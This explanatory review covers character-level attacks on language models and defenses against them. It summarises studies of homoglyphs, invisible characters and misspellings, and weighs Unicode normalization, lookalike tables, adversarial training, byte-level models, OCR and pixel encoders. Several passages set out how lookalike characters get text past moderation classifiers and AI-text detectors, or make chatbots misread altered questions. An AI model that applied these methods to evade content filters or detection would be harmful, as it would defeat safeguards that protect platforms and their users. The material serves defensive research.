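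In *Bad Characters* (2021), Nicholas Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot searched for damaging changes that leave no visible trace. They used homoglyphs (lookalike characters), invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. An evolutionary algorithm generated many candidate changes, kept those that harmed the model's output most, and varied them further. According to the paper, a single change could seriously degrade a vulnerable model, and three were enough to make most of the models practically useless. By comparison, VIPER at a ratio of 10% would make about ten changes in a text of 100 letters.

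Lookalike characters can also help text get past automated moderation and AI-text detectors. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found this for one such detector.

### Current models and altered Chinese characters

Models have changed a lot since 2021, so these results may not hold for current ones. The most extensive recent test, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is in Chinese. It had 12 models from six developers classify 980 messages as hostile to a group, otherwise abusive, benign, or impossible to judge without context. For each message, the test compared a model's answer to the original with its answers to altered versions.

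Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are also characters themselves. For example, 加 ("add") contains 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). One of the two alterations, decomposition, writes these parts side by side as 力口. The other, cross-script substitution, replaces parts with similar-looking characters from another script, such as the Japanese letters カロ. The researchers compiled these replacements by hand and kept only those in which they could still recognise the original.

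They also tested the replacements on two annotators, who identified the original character in 99.13% of 572 altered forms. The rates were 100% for cross-script forms and 99.08% for decomposed ones. These figures imply that only about 30 of the forms were cross-script, so the test provides much weaker evidence about that kind. The test was also easier than normal reading because the annotators saw each form separately and didn't have to work out which parts belonged together. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, though, annotators preferred the cross-script version in 148 cases and the decomposed one in only 20.

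The models had more trouble with the cross-script versions when they received them as text. The results below are for a balanced subset of 157 messages, with a prompt that didn't mention deliberate disguise. The researchers replaced every character that had a substitute in the catalogue. The first three columns of figures show accuracy in percent, and the last shows the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct after cross-script substitution.

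| Model | Original | Decomposed | Cross-script | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4 | 63.1 | 56.7 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7 | 63.7 | 51.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 49.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 | 51.6 | 33.8 | 48.0 |
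| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2 | 42.0 | 35.7 | 43.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 65.1 | 55.9 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

With 157 messages, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about four points, so small differences mean little, but the largest differences are far greater than that error. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on the original messages but lost 21 points, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two. Being good at the task evidently doesn't guarantee robustness. Gemini's result also shows that a model can read text as characters and still handle most of these substitutions. It's hard to say why, since Google has not published how it trained the model.

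Katakana, the Japanese script in the example, is common in multilingual training data. As with Cyrillic а in a model trained on Russian, the problem is probably that the vectors for カ and ロ are good but don't reflect the characters' resemblance to the letters they replace. The catalogue also includes other symbols, some of them probably much rarer.

Across the whole study, accuracy fell by an average of 5.0 percentage points over 176,916 paired comparisons, much less than the table suggests. This average includes versions in which only some of the characters changed, along with different prompts and text presented as images. Accuracy fell from about 50.3% to 45.3%, calculated from the results for the four labels. The rate at which models missed harmful messages rose by 6.1 points, and the rate at which they flagged harmless or unclear messages rose by 4.7 points.

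Models kept only 75.7% of their originally correct answers. The lost answers amount to about 12 percentage points of accuracy, but accuracy fell by only five points, so about seven points' worth of wrong answers must have become right. This suggests that many answers were close calls that almost any change to the text might have reversed. The annotators also found the labels difficult. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

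As with VIPER, the location of the changes mattered. Wang and colleagues marked the words that the correct label depended on, such as an insult or the name of the group it was aimed at. Altering only these words reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, while altering only the rest of the message reduced it by 2.1. The two parts had about the same number of possible replacements, and adjusting for the number of altered characters changed the gap only slightly.

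The prompt also required each model to copy the visible text and then write the intended message before giving a label. In a quarter of the altered cases, the copy differed substantially from the text on the page. Such a difference does not always mean the model misunderstood the text, since a model that turned 力口 back into 加 while copying would have broken the instructions but read the character correctly. The label was correct in 45.3% of cases, but the copy, the recovered message and the label were all correct in 30.4%. So roughly a third of the correct labels came with a faulty copy or recovered message.

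Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped a little. Under cross-script substitution in text, they kept on average 77.6% of their correct answers with the warning, up from 76.2% without it. GPT-5.5 gained more, keeping 76.8% with the warning and 66.7% without it when every eligible character was altered.

### When models repair the text from memory

A study of homework questions written in English suggests how models recover altered text, and when they fail to. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from pasting their assignments into a chatbot. They tried 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course, many from a standard textbook, on ChatGPT and Gemini.

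At first, replacing characters hardly worked. The models solved one well-known problem about irrational numbers even after Alexander and colleagues had altered nearly every character, making the question hard for people to read. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised such problems during training and needed only a few clues to reconstruct them.

The researchers then exploited this habit by changing a detail in a familiar question and writing the new detail with a lookalike character. A classic puzzle starts with an eight-gallon jug of water. When they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6, Gemini still solved the puzzle for eight gallons. In a question about a series of fractions, ChatGPT remarked that some symbols had not displayed properly, assumed the series was the standard one, and solved that instead. The models relied on what usually appears in that place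 instead of the character's shape, which a reader would use.

This also explains why more changes sometimes did less harm. When the researchers replaced four numbers in the series with the same lookalike of 7, ChatGPT read all four as π. This was wrong but consistent, and the answer had the right structure. When they replaced only one number, ChatGPT reverted to the textbook version.

According to the paper, the method eventually worked on all 69 questions. On average it took 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini, with about three altered characters per attempt. The researchers tried new changes until one succeeded, up to 12 times for a single question, so their figures don't show how often the models would fail on a random homoglyph. They also didn't give the model versions or test the questions on readers.

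A more serious gap is that the paper gives no scores for the modified questions in ordinary characters. Models can miss a change to a famous problem even when every letter is normal. In one example from the paper, the researchers deleted the word "rational" from the claim that the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. This makes the claim false, since √2 × √2 is 2, but the models put the word back and "proved" it. Without scores for ordinary characters, it is unclear how many of the other failures were due to homoglyphs.

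### Reasoning models and misspelled text

A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering could, in principle, use some of them to restore the text. The best available test of this, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses misspellings. It altered one letter in each of 10% of the words, either replacing it with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard or swapping it with an adjacent letter in the word. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, questions about everyday physics, questions about how a text continues, and school mathematics problems. The OpenAI models answered 100 questions of each kind, and the smaller open models answered 1,000. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

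| Model | Unaltered | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

These are considerable losses for about one typing error in every ten words. GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning than without it, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the problem. The evidence for this is weak. With wrong keys, accuracy dropped 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. The standard error of this 5.4-point difference would be about 3.5 points if the four sets of answers were independent. The pattern also varied by task. On everyday physics, the model lost only 8 points with reasoning and 16 without. GPT-4o's results were also mixed when the researchers asked it to reason step by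 step. Its accuracy on physics questions with wrong keys rose from 76% to 85%, but swapped letters still reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems from 90% to 70%. The results give no sign that reasoning reliably repairs the text, but they don't establish that it makes things worse either.

Some of the altered questions may also have been impossible for people to answer correctly. If a program swaps the digits of 48, a reader sees 84 and cannot know that it is wrong. Such changes accounted for much of the damage in mathematics. Among problems that four open models had originally solved, swapped letters led to a wrong answer in 77% of the cases where they altered a number and in 33% of the others. Swapped letters lowered GPT-5.4's score most in mathematics with reasoning, from 96% to 73%, but many of the questions it newly got wrong may no longer have had the same meaning.

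Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to the unusual tokens that misspellings create. One of their control experiments suggests that these tokens do less harm if they are familiar. They gave Llama-3.3-70B text with the kind of errors that text-recognition software makes when it confuses characters. These errors broke up more words than wrong keys or swapped letters did, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. With errors in 20% of the words, it went from 88% to 91% on 100 reading-comprehension questions and from 95% to 93% on 100 mathematics questions. The researchers think this is because the resulting fragments follow familiar patterns. Scanned books and documents have put many such errors on the web, so models have probably had many chances to learn them, but hardly any to learn a rare symbol from another script.

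Other researchers have found models to be much more robust. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, shuffled the letters of nearly every word and inserted several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. Many models still performed well, even on text that people could barely read. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the losses above, because a model can keep much of its ability and still make noticeably more errors. But it makes it unlikely that unusual tokens are harmful in themselves. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models on text with typing errors, found no clear relation between model size and robustness.

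Context explains much of the variation in results. A model can often restore a shuffled word or a famous theorem because the rest of the text makes it predictable, but it can't restore a number in a new problem this way. Attacks on such details are the most dangerous. They are also where lookalikes differ most from misspellings, because a reader can still identify the number when a lookalike replaces a 6, but not when another digit does.

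The most direct test would give a strong model the same new questions in ordinary characters and in homoglyphs, with reasoning on and off, and check whether people can still read the altered text. None of these studies runs that test. Zhu and colleagues varied reasoning but used misspellings, while Wang and colleagues used lookalikes but didn't compare levels of reasoning. The studies also don't include the models that leading developers released in the late summer and autumn of 2026, so it remains unknown how well the strongest current systems recover text with homoglyphs.

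## Defenses that keep text as characters or bytes

A defense can spare a model some of this guesswork by connecting the unusual character with the ordinary one it resembles. Several defenses do so without giving the language model itself an image to read. They differ mainly in where the connection comes from, as the example of "dаy" with a Cyrillic а shows:

| Defense | What the network receives | What links а to a |
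|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalization | "dаy", unchanged | nothing |
| Table of lookalikes | "day" | a list of similar characters |
| Training on altered text | "dаy", unchanged | altered examples in training |
| Vectors made from glyphs | nearly the same vectors as for "day" | pictures of single characters |
| Character- or byte-level model | three code points or four bytes | ordinary training text |
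| Text recognition | "day" | a picture of the whole text |

### Unicode normalization

Normalization converts equivalent characters to the same code points. It takes text and returns text, so a developer can run it before any tokenizer without retraining the model. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four versions. NFC and NFD change only canonical equivalents, which should look the same anyway. NFC, for example, would shorten the "Café" with a separate accent from five code points to four. NFKC and NFKD also replace compatibility equivalents, which can look different. (The K stands for "compatibility" because C already stood for "composition".)

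NFKC works in three steps. It breaks each character into the components that Unicode lists for it, puts accents in a fixed order, and then rejoins letters and accents where a single character exists for the combination. In "ﬁx", the first step splits the joined character ﬁ (U+FB01) into f and i. The last step restores only canonical combinations, so the two letters stay separate, leaving an ordinary "fix". NFKC also converts full-width, circled and mathematical letters to ordinary letters, which can undo much of the decorative writing that nearly all the models in Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison handled poorly.

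The Cyrillic а goes through all three steps unchanged because Unicode lists no components for U+0430 and there are no accents to sort or join. The tokenizer therefore splits "dаy" as before.

NFKC also changes text that nobody has tampered with. It turns 2⁵ into 25 and merges mathematical letters whose different styles may stand for different quantities. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying compatibility forms such as NFKC blindly, and compares them to converting text to capitals, which is useful for some purposes but not always appropriate. Di Cristofaro used NFKC for his collection of Instagram posts, but first replaced emojis with written descriptions because NFKC would have altered 31 of them. The trademark sign, for example, becomes the letters TM. He pointed out that such a collection can store the original spelling next to the normalized one. A language model, however, normally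 gets only the normalized text.

### Tables of lookalikes

To repair "dаy", a program needs a list that matches characters by shape, such as the one in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). That list maps the Cyrillic с (U+0441) to the Latin c (U+0063), for example.

The skeletons that programs build from this list aren't suitable input for a language model, though, because they change ordinary characters too. The model would receive "room 1" as "roorn l". A developer therefore has to select only the replacements that turn rare characters into common ones.

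Which characters are rare depends on the language. A table made for English would turn the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into "cop". It would also replace the two middle letters of "град" ("city") with a Latin p and a Latin a, so the tokenizer would break up a correctly spelled Russian word as it breaks up an English word under attack.

One remedy is to replace letters only in words that mix scripts. The standard describes a test that looks up the scripts each character can belong to and checks whether all the characters share one. The test would flag "dаy" because its letters don't share a script. But it misses "ѕсоре" when all five letters are Cyrillic, and it flags a legitimate term like "α-particle", which a table with Greek letters might then change to "a-particle". It would also miss many of the katakana substitutes in Wang and colleagues' Chinese messages, because ordinary Japanese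 combines Chinese characters with katakana and the standard therefore counts the mixture as one writing system.

Some languages need invisible characters, so deleting them is less safe than it seems. The standard gives a Persian example in which deleting a zero-width non-joiner changes a word's appearance and its meaning, from "a letter" to "names of". The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Many emojis also use this joiner to combine several characters, and deleting it splits the emoji of a woman juggling into a juggling person and a female sign.

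### Normalizing the input or the training data

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much normalization helps a detector of AI-written English text. The detector is based on DeBERTa, Microsoft's successor to BERT. The normalization replaces lookalike characters using a hand-picked table, simplifies punctuation, removes accents and invisible characters, and collapses repeated spaces.

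The researchers trained the detector on either raw or normalized text, then tested each version on both. They tested on RAID, a public benchmark with 12 classes of attack and 672,000 texts in its hidden test set. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts the detector caught with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

| Training text | Test text | All AI-written texts | Unattacked texts only |
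|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48 | 95.28 |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52 | 95.44 |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78 | 97.17 |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57 | 96.98 |

Homoglyphs and zero-width spaces cause nearly all the damage in the first row. A detector trained on normalized text caught only 11.05% of raw texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%, and normalizing the test text as well brought both to 96.98%, the same as for unattacked text. The paper's abstract compares 96.98% with 11.05%, but the two results differ in both training and test data. For a detector trained on raw text, normalization improved the detection of homoglyphs by about 11 percentage points.

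Normalizing the training data hurt the detector because RAID contains the same articles in several altered versions. Without their homoglyphs or zero-width spaces, these versions were identical to the originals, so deduplication deleted them, leaving only 1,223 texts in a sample of 1,892. The detector was therefore not trained on these attacks and did much worse when one reached it in the test.

It is less clear that raw training is still better once the test text is normalized. The advantage is then about two points, and three quarters of it also appears on unattacked text, so little of it comes from resisting attacks. Mady and colleagues trained each version only once, and three runs of one version differed by as much as 10.68 points. The 14-point difference between the first and third rows is larger than that spread, but the difference between the second and fourth is much smaller.

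The full recovery on homoglyphs also suggests that the hand-picked table covered the substitutes RAID uses. An attacker who knew the table could choose others. On test sets without such characters, normalization made almost no difference. These sets were all English, so they don't measure the harm of removing accents from a language that relies on them. In German, for example, "schön" ("beautiful") would become "schon" ("already").

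### Altered training text and pictures of characters

A developer can also train the model on altered examples instead of repairing the text, which is called adversarial training. Eger and colleagues tried this against VIPER in 2019. During training, they replaced characters with a probability of 20%, because higher rates didn't seem to help in early trials. They then tested the models on text in which VIPER had replaced half the characters using the description-based space. The phrase-grouping model recovered 17 percentage points of its normal score and the part-of-speech tagger about 12. The pronunciation model didn't improve on this test, but it did improve on text with VIPER's simple accents, some of which may have appeared in its training data.

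Random replacements during training also helped, though less than similar-looking ones. The benefit therefore seems to come partly from learning to manage without some of the letters and partly from learning which characters look alike.

In the same study, Eger and colleagues also gave the network information about shape by replacing each character's learned vector with its picture vector from VIPER's image-based space. They kept these vectors fixed during training. If the font draws Cyrillic а and Latin a alike, their vectors are the same from the start. This helped a lot with pronunciation but slightly lowered the results for parts of speech and phrases. In those two tasks, a further network combined the characters into word vectors and apparently lost much of the information about shape. To check this, the researchers compared the vectors of altered and original text and found them only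 slightly more similar than in a network without pictures.

Combining altered training text with pictures of the characters worked better than either method alone. With half the characters replaced, the combination recovered about 20 points for the part-of-speech tagger. Altered training text alone recovered 12, and pictures alone made the tagger slightly worse. A network may have to encounter altered text before it learns to use the characters' shapes.

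Eger and colleagues also tested a simpler repair, which replaces each non-standard character with the standard one whose picture is most similar, in effect using a program-compiled table of lookalikes. Against VIPER's simple accents, it restored nearly all of the models' normal performance. For one insulting comment, the accents reduced the toxicity score from 3.29 to 0.11, where 4 was correct. The repair raised it to 3.57, while combining altered training with pictures raised it only to 2.05. With the more varied replacements from the description-based space, the combined method did better than the repair in every task except toxic-comment classification.

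Neither method solved the problem. The pictures are compared pixel by pixel, so a small raised s hardly resembles a normal one. When VIPER replaced 90% of the characters, the phrase-grouping model stayed below 60% of its normal score even with both methods combined. Adversarial training still has limits in newer networks. Mady and colleagues trained another version of their detector on the full RAID training set, which contains roughly six times as many altered texts. This version caught 0.55 percentage points more of RAID's AI-written texts but 3.42 points fewer in another collection, MAGE.

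### Models that read characters or bytes

A model can also do without subword tokens. CANINE, which Google researchers published in 2021, reads text as code points. To avoid a huge table with a row for each code point, it uses hash functions, fixed calculations that assign each one to a limited number of rows. For example, a hash function could multiply the code point by 31, divide by 16,384 and keep the remainder. Latin a (97) would then get row 3,007 and Cyrillic а (1,072) would get row 464. CANINE applies several such functions, looks up a short vector for each and joins the vectors. Two characters may share a row for one function but are unlikely to do so for all of them.

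A model that hashes characters to embedding rows has no unknown characters, but the hashing doesn't give similar vectors to characters that look alike. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) says such models do give these characters similar vectors, but any similarity would have to come from training.

Their own experiment suggests that training didn't provide enough of it. A CANINE model answering questions about short passages had an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, of 67.6 out of 100. The score fell to 5.0 when a program searched for the most harmful way to add at most five accents or similar marks to each input. These marks are visible, and the lower score reflects the worst changes the search found, not the average effect of random ones. The experiment didn't test a subword model under the same attack, so it doesn't show that reading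 characters is worse.

ByT5, also published by Google in 2021, reads the bytes of the UTF-8 encoding. Its small vocabulary freed parameters for more layers, and its designers made the part that reads the input three times as deep as the part that writes the output. Replacing a letter with a homoglyph changes only that letter's bytes, but the bytes for Latin "a" (61) and Cyrillic "а" (D0 B0) have nothing in common, so the model can learn that the letters look alike only from its training text. This fits Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison, in which the byte-level model did well with homoglyphs but badly with decorative letters.

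Earlier findings conflict on how robust such models are. Mielke and colleagues cite evidence that character-level models cope better with noise. They also cite a survey by Jindřich Libovický and colleagues, which found that character-level translation systems were no more robust to unfamiliar subject matter, and a study of noisy text written by internet users, which reached a similar conclusion.

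Reading text as bytes makes sequences longer, which takes more computation. By Altıntaş and colleagues' fertility figures, an English text is about 3.4 times as long for ByT5 as for GPT-2, so a standard Transformer would have to make about 11 times as many comparisons between positions. Sequences are even longer for some other scripts. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते has six code points and takes 18 bytes, while "hello" takes five. Mielke and colleagues point out that this could make a byte-level model more expensive for people who don't write in the Latin alphabet.

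CANINE reduces the cost by shortening the sequence before most of its layers process it. It was designed for labelling text, however, and not for writing it. The Byte Latent Transformer, which researchers at Meta presented in 2024, can also write text, and it groups bytes according to how predictable they are. A small network first estimates the probability p of each possible next byte. The uncertainty of this prediction is its entropy:

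H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 0 bits if one byte is certain and 8 bits if all 256 are equally likely. It is low after "docto", where the next letter is easy to predict, and much higher after the space that follows "doctor", where many letters are possible. The model starts a new group of bytes wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. It converts each group into one vector, processes the vectors with a large network, and uses another small network to turn the results back into bytes. Predictable text therefore needs fewer steps of the large network.

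An unexpected character may disturb this grouping. The small network is unlikely to predict D0 after the d of an English word, and its predictions for the bytes that follow may also be less certain. The altered word could then be split into different groups from the original, much as it is split into different subword tokens. A model that processes bytes one at a time avoids this problem but loses the savings from grouping.

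### Reading the text back from an image

One defense is to draw the incoming text as an image, convert the image back into characters with optical character recognition (OCR), and give those characters to an ordinary language model. The model needs no changes, and no one has to compile a list of lookalike characters.

If an altered text x′ looks exactly like the original x, then

render(x′) = render(x), so OCR(render(x′)) = OCR(render(x))

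as long as the OCR program always reads the same image the same way. The language model then receives identical text in both cases. This applies to any homoglyph that the font draws identically, as well as to invisible characters and to control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen.

The benefit here follows from the design, but the pipeline's accuracy depends on the OCR program. Boucher and colleagues used Microsoft's TrOCR, which read short, unaltered English sentences almost without error. With TrOCR reading its input, an English–French translation model scored 60.9 on chrF, a 100-point measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one. A toxic-comment classifier with the same protection labelled 87.6% of comments correctly. The main results don't include the same models without OCR, so they don't show how much the extra step lowers accuracy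 on ordinary text or raises it on text with homoglyphs.

The OCR pipeline has to run a second neural network on every input. The language model receives only the OCR output, so it can't check the image to correct a mistake such as an 8 read as a 6. Small visible marks can make OCR misread letters that people recognise easily. Some text is ambiguous even without an attack. Cyrillic "сор" and Latin "cop" look the same in most fonts, so the OCR program has to use the surrounding words to choose a script. Pixel encoders avoid this choice because they pass the image directly to the language model.

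## Encoders that read text as an image

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into vectors for later layers. A pixel encoder takes a picture of the text as input, so the network has to learn how shapes relate to words.

### Translating from pictures of sentences

Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, built a translation system with such an encoder. The system renders the source sentence as a grayscale image, then moves a window as tall as the image along the line and cuts out a slice at each stop. In one setting for German, the window was 30 pixels wide and moved 10 pixels at a time, so most parts of the image appeared in three slices each.

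A convolution processes each slice, computing every output value from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of pixels. It uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect a stroke anywhere in the slice. A linear layer then condenses the result into one vector per slice, and these vectors replace the rows from an embedding table. The rest of the system is an ordinary Transformer, which still outputs the English translation in subword tokens.

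The researchers trained systems for seven source languages, each on about 200,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. On clean text, the visual system scored 35.1 BLEU for German, compared with 33.6 for a carefully tuned subword system. For the other six languages, it scored 0.4 to 1.3 points lower than the subword system. With a step of 10 pixels, a German sentence took up 65.5 slices on average, about twice the number of subword tokens, and training took twice as long.

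The systems then had to translate altered text without having trained on any. One test reversed the "dаy" example by putting Latin lookalikes into Russian words. Even when the researchers replaced every letter that had a lookalike, the visual system's score barely changed, while the subword system's fell towards zero. A character-level system scored only 0.2 BLEU with half the words affected. Another test added the vowel marks that Arabic writers usually omit. These marks increase the inked area by only 1–5%, but they lowered the visual system's score by at most 4 BLEU points and the subword system's by up to 31. On German text with scrambled letters, the visual system scored 25.9 and the subword system 1.9.

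On text with natural errors, from Reddit comments and patent abstracts, the differences were much smaller:

| Source text | Subwords | Characters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, Reddit | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Japanese, Reddit | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| German, Reddit | 18.2 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Russian, patents | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

A character-level system did about as well as the visual one in every language except Japanese. These were small systems from 2021 with little training data, so their collapse on heavily altered text is weak evidence of how much quality a current translation system would lose. The lookalike test is still useful because its outcome depends on how rendering works and hardly at all on the size of the system.

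### PIXEL, step by step

A translation system learns only from translated sentences, which are scarce. Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022, *Language Modelling with Pixels*) instead trained a general-purpose encoder on unlabelled text, as Google had done with BERT. They called it PIXEL and based its design on ViT-MAE, an image model that learns by filling in hidden parts of photographs.

The renderer draws text on a strip 16 pixels high and up to 8,464 pixels wide. It then cuts the strip into as many as 529 non-overlapping patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A patch holds roughly two letters. An all-black patch marks the end of the text, and the network ignores any blank patches after it.

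Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. PIXEL multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector of the same length, then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It uses the same matrix for every patch. The matrix has 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000, while BERT's embedding table, with about 30,000 rows of the same width, has about 23 million. This difference accounts for most of the gap between BERT's 110 million parameters and the 86 million in PIXEL's encoder.

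During pretraining, PIXEL hides a quarter of the patches. It hides them in runs of one to six, with an average of 3.1, because a single hidden patch would often leave the model only part of a letter or word to complete. The encoder's 12 layers process the visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, then inserts a placeholder at each gap and tries to predict the missing pixels. Its error is

loss = (1/|Q|) Σ ‖normalize(xᵢ) − oᵢ‖², summed over all patches i in Q

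where Q is the set of hidden patches that contain text, xᵢ the true pixels of a patch and oᵢ the predicted ones. Normalizing a patch means subtracting its average brightness and dividing by its standard deviation.

PIXEL therefore never assigns probabilities to words, so it has no perplexity in the usual sense. When it is uncertain, its output is blurred. Suppose two words fit a gap equally well, and a certain pixel is black (1) in one and white (0) in the other. If the model predicts g for that pixel, its expected squared error is ½g² + ½(1 − g)², which is lowest at g = ½, a medium grey. Rust and colleagues' sample reconstructions show overlapping, blurred words in long gaps. Because the decoder doesn't produce distinct words, PIXEL cannot be used to write text.

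The model was trained on rendered text from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.1 billion words in total, close to the 3.3 billion used to train BERT. Training took eight days on eight graphics processors.

To use PIXEL for a task, a developer replaces the decoder with a task head, a small classifier that works on the encoder's output. Fine-tuning then trains the encoder and head together on labelled examples, with no patches hidden. For tasks that label individual words, the renderer starts each word in a new patch so that no patch belongs to two words.

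On clean English, PIXEL was somewhat worse than BERT:

| Task | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Grammatical structure of sentences | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Inference between two sentences (MNLI) | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 60.3 | 38.4 |
| Average of the GLUE benchmark | 80.0 | 74.1 |

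GLUE is a collection of English tests that includes SST-2, MNLI and CoLA. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. PIXEL came close to BERT on grammatical labelling but was further behind on tasks that depend on the meaning of a whole sentence. It did far better than BERT in several scripts missing from BERT's vocabulary.

### Two characters per patch

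Part of PIXEL's deficit comes from cutting the image every 16 pixels regardless of where words begin, so a word can start at any of 16 positions within a patch. The word "the" can therefore produce 16 different sets of patches, and more when the patches include parts of neighbouring words. *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (Lotz, Salesky and colleagues, 2023) lists PIXEL's most frequent patches, which are largely "the" and "he" in slightly different positions. The network has to learn that all these patches mean the same thing, and many other patches appear only once in training.

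Lotz and colleagues changed the renderer so that a patch holds at most two characters and every word starts in a new patch, with white space filling the rest. "Growing" then always becomes "gr", "ow", "in" and "g", sharing its first two patches with "grow" and its last two with "walking".

With this renderer, a model of 22 million parameters averaged 75.4 on GLUE, compared with 71.0 for a same-sized model with the original renderer. The small model also scored slightly higher than the original PIXEL, which is four times as large. A full-sized version reached 78.0, two points below BERT. The new renderer made no difference on grammatical structure, though in that task the original renderer also starts each word in a new patch during fine-tuning.

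The extra white space makes sequences longer, and the model becomes dependent on the layout. When Lotz and colleagues pretrained the small model with two characters per patch and fine-tuned it with the original renderer, its GLUE average fell from 75.4 to 53.0. Fixed pairs also bring back some of a tokenizer's behavior. The model's vectors for rare words lie close together, much as they do in subword models, apparently because training has separated them less. If the font draws Cyrillic а and Latin a alike, a pair of d and Cyrillic а would be no rarer than d and Latin a, but a pair with a visibly odd letter would be rarer.

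### Why a lookalike should do little harm

The main argument for rendering concerns the matrix that turns patches into vectors. Call it E, and suppose that an attacker changes a patch x into x′. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so

Ex′ − Ex = E(x′ − x)

The change in the vector depends only on the pixels that differ. The vector stays exactly the same if no pixels differ, and if a few do, it moves by at most the length of x′ − x times a constant that depends on E. An embedding table has no such limit, because a new character gets a new token number, which selects a row with no built-in relation to the old row.

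A miniature patch, three pixels wide and four high, is enough to show the difference. Let 1 stand for ink and 0 for blank paper, and let the projection produce two numbers from the inked pixels:

first number = 0.3 × left column + 0.1 × middle column − 0.2 × right column

second number = 0.2 × row 1 − 0.1 × row 2 + 0.1 × row 3 + 0.1 × row 4

For Latin o, the columns contain 3, 2 and 3 inked pixels, and the rows contain 3, 2, 3 and 0. The first number is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the second is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7.

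| Character | Pixels, row by row | Vector | Distance from Latin o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin o | 111 101 111 000 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0 |
| Cyrillic о | 111 101 111 000 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0 |
| ọ, with a dot below | 111 101 111 010 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.14 |
| c | 111 100 111 000 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.22 |
| l | 010 010 010 000 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.54 |

In an embedding table, Latin o might have the row (0.4, −0.9) and Cyrillic о the row (−0.7, 0.3). The distance between them would be 1.63, but it could just as well be any other number.

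The argument holds for the Cyrillic letter because, as with text recognition, identical pictures lead to identical output, whatever the later layers do. For visibly altered letters such as ọ, it also assumes that the later layers suppress the right differences. Both ọ and c differ from o by one pixel, but an English reader ignores the dot and takes the c for a different letter. The later layers have to magnify some small differences and suppress others, and a network can only learn which ones from its training text. A model trained only on clean English has had few chances to learn that a dot under an o doesn't matter.

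Whether a distance counts as short also depends on how close other representations are. Lotz and colleagues found that randomly chosen words are more similar to each other at the input layer of a pixel model than at that of BERT. A small shift may therefore still move a patch's representation towards that of a patch with a different meaning.

Layout also matters. If a lookalike is one pixel wider than the original letter, PIXEL's renderer shifts all the text after it by one pixel, which changes every later patch. If each patch instead holds two characters, the later patches don't change. The argument also depends on the font, because PIXEL can have trouble with text drawn differently from its training text.

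### Results on altered text

Rust and colleagues tested PIXEL with the attacks from Eger and Benz's benchmark, but took their lookalike characters from the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters. When PIXEL and BERT labelled parts of speech, most attacks did little damage to either, but lookalikes cut BERT's accuracy to 38%, while PIXEL's stayed above 92%. Both models did worse under attack on a test of inference between sentences, but PIXEL's performance generally dropped less.

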